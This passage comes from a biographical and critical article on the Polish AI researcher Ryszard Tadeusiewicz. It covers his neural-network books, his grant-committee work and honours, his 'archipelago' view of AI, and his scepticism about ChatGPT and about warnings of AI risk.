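With a learning rate of 0.5, a winning neuron with weights 0.2 and 0.6 moves to 0.5 and 0.5 when it receives the input 0.8 and 0.4. The program can also move the winner's neighbours on the grid, so that over many examples nearby neurons come to respond to similar inputs and the grid becomes a map of those inputs. Macukow recommends including the neighbours, especially early in training, when the network is still chaotic.

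Kapusta tested this. Using recordings that Wiesław Wszołek supplied, he made pictures with and without the neighbourhood, first for whole words and then for isolated speech sounds, and then looked for the best settings. Testing both words and isolated sounds is sensible because a method that separates single sounds clearly may blur a word, in which the sounds run together.

The thesis gives the doctor a picture without a score or diagnosis. Its medical value therefore depends on whether different doctors would rank patients' severity in the same order from the same maps, and whether that ranking would match how well listeners understood the patients. Kapusta argues that sight can take in more than hearing and is free of the habits formed by normal speech. Without those habits, however, a doctor would have to learn to read the maps from scratch.

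### Books with programs

*Sieci neuronowe* was a book for professionals. At the end of 1994 the computer monthly *Enter* asked Tadeusiewicz for one article that would explain the subject to everybody else. He expected to write it in an evening, but it became a series that ran in every issue from January 1995 to March 1996. In 1998 he turned the articles into a book, *Elementarne wprowadzenie do sieci neuronowych z przykładowymi programami* ("An Elementary Introduction to Neural Networks with Example Programs").

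Readers wore out the library copies, but the field was changing so fast that Tadeusiewicz decided against a new edition and instead wrote the 2007 book with Tomasz Gąciarz, Barbara Borowik and Bartosz Leper. It came out in 500 copies with support from Microsoft, and is written for school pupils and students in the informal second person.

The reader starts with a program that simulates a single neuron, then trains simple networks and moves on to backpropagation. Later programs cover Kohonen networks and Hopfield networks, which can restore a stored picture from a damaged copy. Throughout the chapters, the reader changes something and watches what happens, for example by starting a Kohonen network with weights spread too widely. This teaches the subject well because many of a network's failures are easier to see than to derive.

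The American publisher CRC Press released the book in English in 2014 as *Exploring Neural Networks with C#*, with R. Chaki and N. Chaki replacing the three Polish co-authors. In the 2024 lecture, Tadeusiewicz says that the Americans discovered the book through the Indians.

He also dates the Moscow edition to 2008, but AGH's list of his books gives 2011 and an ISBN, and is more likely to be right. The dates may have been confused because the Russian edition has the same title as the 1998 book and the same four authors as the 2007 one.

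The lexicon he wrote with Maciej Szaleniec in 2015 is for people who want to use a neural network without studying the theory. Most entries fit on one page, including a drawing. In the introduction, Tadeusiewicz and Szaleniec describe neural networks as a popular computing technique that no longer excites anyone very much, though deep learning had already transformed image recognition by then. The lexicon has no entry for deep learning or for convolutional networks, the kind most used for images. A Russian edition followed in 2021.

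### Was he the pioneer?

In the 2024 lecture, which marked that year's Nobel Prizes for work on neural networks, Tadeusiewicz explains why he is qualified to tell their history. He says he began the first Polish research on them in the early 1990s and received the title "Pioneer of neural networks in Poland".

Tadeusiewicz doesn't say who gave him the title of pioneer or when. The selection of his honours that his university published in 2022 includes several other titles but not this one. It may have been an informal distinction, perhaps from a conference or a society. Without a known source or date, the title adds little to the evidence of his work.

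In his own article, Tadeusiewicz credits Ryszard Michalski and Jacek Karpiński with the first Polish perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise handwritten letters. By his own account, then, he was not a pioneer in the sense of being the first person in Poland to build a neural network. Michalski began work at the Polish Academy of Sciences in 1962 and emigrated to the United States in 1970, so their machine was almost certainly older than the electronic dog.

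Tadeusiewicz later met Michalski and asked him about the device. He found Michalski modest about it, whereas Karpiński's autobiographies described his own work as an event of worldwide importance. *AI a sprawa polska* (2023), an outside account in the magazine of the Polish Information Processing Society, confirms that the two men built a system that learned to read handwritten characters and that it worked quite well. It describes the device only as a learning system, so Tadeusiewicz is the source for calling it a perceptron. However, he had questioned one of the builders and had no reason to credit others with a first that he might have claimed himself.

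The claim that Tadeusiewicz started Polish research on neural networks is no stronger. According to Macukow, Ryszard Gawroński and his team at the Academy's Institute of Automation worked on them extensively during the lean years, and some of Gawroński's ideas came back later under other names. Dating the start of Polish research to the early 1990s would also exclude much of Tadeusiewicz's own earlier record, including Wilusz's 1983 doctorate.

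He may have meant modern research, on multilayer networks trained by backpropagation. That would explain the date but make the claim much smaller. Józef Korbicz, Andrzej Obuchowicz and Dariusz Uciński published their own Polish textbook in 1994, so they were probably working on the subject at about the same time.

His claim to have written the first Polish textbook on neural networks is much stronger. The lexicon's bibliography lists *Sieci neuronowe* in 1993, the book by Korbicz and his colleagues a year later, and four more in 1996. The claim is Tadeusiewicz's own, but he has made it in print since at least 2007, and an earlier book would easily refute it. Gawroński's group would be a likely source of such a book.

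He may also have been the most influential teacher of the subject, but that is harder to establish. The citations, the doctoral theses and more than a year of magazine articles make him a strong candidate, and he reached readers whom a university course would have missed. He ends the lecture by complaining that nobody at AGH appreciates this. But Korbicz, Leszek Rutkowski and others also wrote textbooks and trained researchers, and he edited two large collections on neural networks with them, in 2000 and 2013. A fair ranking would need comparable figures for their books.

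## Academies, honours and present activity

### Grants and degrees

Tadeusiewicz also helped decide who received funding for research in Poland. He calls his election to KBN, the State Committee for Scientific Research, the most important event of his scientific career. AGH's English curriculum vitae dates the election to 1990, but parliament did not create the committee until 12 January 1991, a date he gives in his memoir *Wspomnienie o moich działaniach w KBN*, which seems to have gone online in April 2026. AGH's 2004 list of his posts also dates the start of his first term to 1991.

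Under communism, he writes, party appointees who knew little about science divided the research money, and funding depended on access to them. KBN gave the decision to scientists elected by other scientists. It had twelve teams of five members, and everyone with a doctorate or higher could nominate candidates. For the second election, in 1994, KBN sent out 49,800 nomination forms and got 26,358 back.

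Tadeusiewicz never found out who nominated him in 1991. He campaigned for Henryk Górecki, the director of his institute. AGH's rector, Jan Janowski, wrote an open letter supporting Górecki and one other AGH professor, and did not mention Tadeusiewicz. At 44, Tadeusiewicz thought he was too young and too little known, and that any vote for him would be wasted.

He nevertheless won a seat on the team for basic technical sciences. The team divided regular funding among universities and state institutes in engineering and graded most technical faculties. About 30 per cent of the money went to grants for particular projects, which were new in Poland. Tadeusiewicz chose two panels of experts for these grants, one for biocybernetics and biomedical engineering and one for electrical engineering. The experts met in September 1991 to share out the applications, took them home for a week and then ranked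 them. The team funded the best ones until the money ran out, so one application in five succeeded.

Most of the appeals came from people who could not believe that an eminent professor had lost to an unknown doctor. Occasionally Tadeusiewicz found that a panel had overlooked something, and he corrected the ranking. More often he explained what was weak in the professor's project and good in the doctor's.

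In the memoir he overstates his influence when he claims to have fundamentally affected nearly all the state's spending on science, since his team was one of twelve and dealt only with engineering. But he had unusual power in his own field. In November 1991 KBN's leaders also put him in charge of the section for technology in medicine, which belonged to the separate commission for applied research. The section had not yet awarded any grants because nobody suitable could be found to run it. He therefore oversaw both basic and applied research in biomedical engineering.

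He used this position to find money for a new building for PAN's Institute of Biocybernetics and Biomedical Engineering, whose application nobody at KBN had wanted to handle. The institute was cramped and may well have had the best case. But according to the 2004 list, he joined its scientific board in 1993, probably while he was still securing instalments for the building. A rival institute could reasonably have objected.

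He won a second term in 1994, this time on the applied side, and chaired the computer science section from 1997. He writes that he had never sought a managerial post before KBN, and that coping with the work there led him to stand for rector. He had held managerial posts since the 1970s, so he presumably means he had not competed for them.

Tadeusiewicz was also an elected member of the central commission that decides on professorial titles. His curriculum vitae dates his membership from 2001, while the 2004 list gives 2003–2005, probably a later term. By 2022 he had reviewed 345 doctoral theses, given opinions in 178 habilitation cases and assessed 161 applications for the title of professor. The habilitation figure excludes the confidential opinions he wrote for the commission. In 2011 he returned to work on grants as chairman of an expert panel at the National Science Centre, one of the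 agencies that now fund Polish research.

### Academies and societies

PAU, the academy in Kraków, elected him a corresponding member in January 1998, the month he became rector. PAN elected him a corresponding member in March 2002 and a full member in 2013. At PAU he helped start commissions on geoinformatics and on technical sciences, and was the first chairman of the latter. He was elected president of PAN's Kraków branch in 2010 and re-elected more than once. The date he left the post is uncertain.

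Two of his foreign academies are easy to mistake for more famous ones. In February 2000 he became a foreign member of the Russian Academy of Natural Sciences, which is separate from the Russian Academy of Sciences, the country's main state academy. In September 2003 he joined the Académie Européenne des Sciences, des Arts et des Lettres in Paris. His AGH curriculum vitae lists it as the "French Academy", but it is not the French national academy of sciences.

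He was a founding member of the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI) in 1981. PTI (2026) held its 45th-anniversary conference on 14 May 2026, which supports the 1981 founding date. AGH has also called him the society's initiator, though its 2004 list includes only his founding membership. He headed the society's arbitration body from 1985 to 1992 and helped to revive its regional branch in 1998. He was also a founding member of the Polish Neural Networks Society and its vice-president from 1995.

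Tadeusiewicz reviewed papers for *Neurocomputing* and *Biological Cybernetics*, was an advisory editor of *Machine Graphics & Vision*, and co-edited proceedings of ICAISC, an international AI conference that Polish researchers organise.

### Honours and popular science

By 2022 fourteen universities had made Tadeusiewicz an honorary doctor or an honorary professor. At least one of these titles, from the mining university in Dnipropetrovsk, Ukraine, in February 2002, was a professorship, so at most thirteen were doctorates. The technical universities of Wrocław and Częstochowa awarded theirs in autumn 2002, Ivano-Frankivsk in Ukraine a year later, and Zielona Góra on 7 June 2005. The earliest came from Ansted International University in Kuala Lumpur in July 2001. Ansted's accreditation is unclear, so its degree should not be counted as equal to those from state universities.

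His state honours include three classes of the Order of Polonia Restituta, the highest being the Commander's Cross with Star. In 2021, after fifty years of research, he received the education minister's award for lifetime achievement.

AGH made him an honorary professor on 5 July 2024. According to AGH University (2024), this is the highest distinction it can give an employee, and he received it for developing biocybernetics, biomedical engineering, medical computing and AI, and for promoting a broad education for engineers. Piotr Augustyniak, who had known him as a teacher and mentor for 35 years, gave the speech in his honour. Tadeusiewicz then lectured on the beginnings of biomedical engineering at AGH.

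He has twice won a national award for popularising science. The second award, for 2018, drew a record 140 candidates, according to *Professor Ryszard Tadeusiewicz, the Winner of the Main Award*, a notice from the Villa Decius Association, a Kraków cultural association that he headed. His popular work included a newspaper column, regular broadcasts, a blog and books for children aged 7 to 12. He could be blunt in print, as in a 2012 article in the daily *Rzeczpospolita* whose title means "The Universities Have Prostituted Themselves".

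AGH's *Journalism and commentaries* (2024) lists six pieces he published in the university's bulletin from the start of 2023 to July 2024. Judging from their titles, nearly all are reminiscences. One covers his work at KBN, so the 2026 memoir may be a new version of it. He ends the memoir by complaining that it is convenient to forget people who served in the past. He writes that the biocybernetics institute forgot what he had done for its building once its director, Maciej Nałęcz, died.

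In September 2025 he wrote for PTI about the early days of Comarch, a Polish software company with more than 6,000 employees. Its founder, Janusz Filipiak, was Tadeusiewicz's former student and worked in the next room at AGH. In *Historia potrafi zaskakiwać* (Tadeusiewicz, 2025), he recalls that Filipiak and twelve of Filipiak's own students treated building the company as a team game, in which each had a clear area and goal. Tadeusiewicz still publishes research, including the 2025 work on liver tumours.

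### The archipelago

Tadeusiewicz has been explaining AI to the public for half a century. In December 1976 he wrote an article for a legal newspaper on whether a computer could act as a judge, and sketched a system that would advise judges. His best-known account of the field is "The Archipelago of Artificial Intelligence", a series of five articles published from December 2020 to April 2021 in *Napędy i Sterowanie*, a trade monthly for engineers. The series became a book at the end of 2021, as he recalls in *Refleksje nad sztuczną inteligencją* (Tadeusiewicz, 2023).

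In this picture, AI is a single field in name only. People invented many methods to make machines more useful, but most have nothing in common, so he draws them as separate islands in an ocean of ignorance. He attributes the gaps to the methods' different origins. Symbolic methods manipulate abstract symbols by the rules of logic or algebra. Neural networks imitate parts of the brain. Genetic algorithms imitate evolution by testing many candidate solutions and letting the best ones have "offspring". Fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, is modelled on the imprecise way people think.

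The symbolic islands have steep shores, because a beginner has to learn a lot of formal logic or an unusual programming language before using them. Their peaks are high but narrow. A program that plays chess well cannot play draughts. Solving a Rubik's cube and planning a robot's actions both require putting steps in the right order, but adapting a program from the first task to the second takes a great deal of work. Some methods combine two islands, for example neural networks and fuzzy logic. Tadeusiewicz compares these combined methods to the Colossus of Rhodes, standing with a foot on each island.

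If he is right, success on one island is weak evidence about the others, an engineer has to choose a method for each new problem, and it makes little sense to ask what "AI" as a whole will do next. His own work in AI fits this view well. His picture grammars for X-rays, for instance, were of no use for recognising speech.

It fits the AI of late 2026 less well. Large neural networks now write text and programs, interpret images and prove theorems, and he had given theorem proving as an early success of symbolic methods. A single method now does work that he had spread over several islands, and an advance in it can improve all of that work at once. The islands haven't disappeared altogether, since the programs that check the networks' proofs line by line are symbolic, and a neural network working with a proof checker is one of his hybrids.

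By 2023 he had partly revised the map with Wacław Iszkowski, a computer scientist active in PTI. Their article in PAN's quarterly *Nauka*, *Na marginesie dyskusji o sztucznej inteligencji* (Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz, 2023), describes learning systems as the dominant region and neural networks as its most important part.

### Benefits, jobs and ChatGPT

Tadeusiewicz broadly favours AI. The motto of an April 2022 lecture, *Rozwój sztucznej inteligencji* (Tadeusiewicz, 2022), was that artificial intelligence is better than natural stupidity. In the October 2023 article he argues mainly from economics, citing a survey in which 56 per cent of firms had introduced AI somewhere in their business by 2021 and an estimate that AI will add 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030. The survey is better evidence that firms adopted AI than that they benefited from it, and it is too early to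 judge the estimate.

He wrote that everything pointed to AI as the profession with the best future, and that young people therefore wanted to study it. His forecast looks less certain now that AI does much of the programming that beginners used to do, and researchers disagree on whether it is reducing the number of jobs for young people. In their joint article, he and Iszkowski also discussed the fears of journalists, authors and scriptwriters that AI systems would first absorb their work and then replace them.

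He was much less friendly to ChatGPT's users, complaining that people who knew nothing could record a dialogue or two with the program and then present themselves as experts. He compared them to the subjects of eighteenth-century parlour games with electricity, who hung from the ceiling on silk straps while their hair stood on end, and afterwards described the sparks and the "electric kisses". He wrote that if people had stopped there, nobody would have got any use out of electricity.

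It's a good comparison, but he drew a doubtful forecast from it. He feared that the flood of instant experts would slow useful applications of AI. Instead, programmers and scientists began using successors to the same language models in their work, the kind of professional use he had been asking for.

He also doubted that making language models larger would keep producing effects as spectacular as ChatGPT's first appearance, and he questioned whether a computer that could write anything on any subject would be of any use. By late 2026 such models are clearly useful, so his suspicion that they would be of little use was wrong. He may have been partly right about size, since the models also improved because developers found better ways to train them.

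These doubts reflected his view that a language model is a "stochastic parrot". In their joint article, he and Iszkowski say that it thoughtlessly repeats fragments of the texts it was trained on and builds its answer by looking for the most probable next piece. Looking for the most probable next piece is a fair outline of how such a model produces text, but it doesn't establish that the model only repeats fragments. The calculation that makes one word more probable than another can be very complicated, and a proof that nobody had found before can't be a repeated fragment.

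The parrot argument is also hard to reconcile with his own earlier views. In the archipelago series he defined AI by behaviour, saying that a machine has it when it does things we would attribute to intelligence in a person. He admitted that this definition was imprecise, but it doesn't depend on what happens inside the machine. He had taken the same approach in the 1980s to whether computers "understood" speech. Yet in October 2023 he wrote that nobody had built a thinking machine "to this day". That claim was already debatable by his behavioural standard, and the systems of 2026 make it very hard to defend.

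He had been more open-minded in *Rozmowa z Prof. Ryszardem Tadeusiewiczem* (2011), an interview for PAN's magazine *Academia*. He predicted that computers would outpace the brain as a jet outpaces an infantryman. He said people still had an advantage in creative work, such as making a scientific theory or music from nothing, but wondered whether machines might master that too. Although he only raised it as a question, later developments have supported the idea better than most of what he wrote in 2023.

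### Authors' rights and the danger to humanity

The clearest call for legal action is in the joint article. Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz object that AI companies take articles, posts and photographs people have put online over many years, use them for free and lose track of the sources. Their main example is Wikipedia, which unpaid volunteers write and edit, and which asks anyone who reuses its text to name the source. They also describe a vicious circle in which AI systems put false statements on the internet, the statements get into Wikipedia, and later AI systems learn from them.

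AI companies reply that a model learns from texts much as a person does, and that learning from a work is not copying it. This reply is stronger against the charge of copying than against the complaint about missing sources, and courts are still settling the legal question. The article Tadeusiewicz published alone that October is based on the joint one but omits the argument about authors' rights, which may therefore owe more to Iszkowski.

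Both articles dismiss warnings that AI could endanger humanity. Tadeusiewicz mainly objects that the warnings come from people, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, who have great authority in other fields but have never built or seriously used AI. He applies the same test to people who claim that AI is impossible. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued this from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Tadeusiewicz is right to ask whether the theorem rules out AI, since nobody has shown that human thinking escapes such limits.

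He treats Penrose's argument better than Hawking's, because he disputes Penrose's reasoning but mostly objects that Hawking was in the wrong profession. He also writes that Hawking signed an open letter in 2015 in which the Future of Life Institute called for an end to work on AI. The institute's letter on AI that January asked for research on making it safe and beneficial. The institute called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems in March 2023, five years after Hawking's death.

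Tadeusiewicz's objection about expertise was already out of date when he published it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had built AI himself and helped make backpropagation widely known, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton later shared the Nobel Prize in Physics that Tadeusiewicz celebrated in his 2024 lecture.

In the joint article, Tadeusiewicz and Iszkowski add that engineers like themselves care only about "weak" AI, which solves practical problems, and not about "strong" AI, which would fully match human intelligence. This is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it offers little reassurance, because a machine can do serious damage without matching people in everything, especially if it acts without supervision. Tadeusiewicz came close to this point when he retold the Greek myth of Talos, the bronze giant that guarded Crete and threw rocks at hostile ships.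 He found Talos disturbingly similar to some modern combat robots.

Eight months later, *Napędy i Sterowanie* printed a more direct answer by the Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala. In *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, Sotala (2024) argues that people working on AI safety have to think like computer security specialists. They should look for ways a system could go wrong, rather than assume it is safe because somebody has a plausible plan for making it work.
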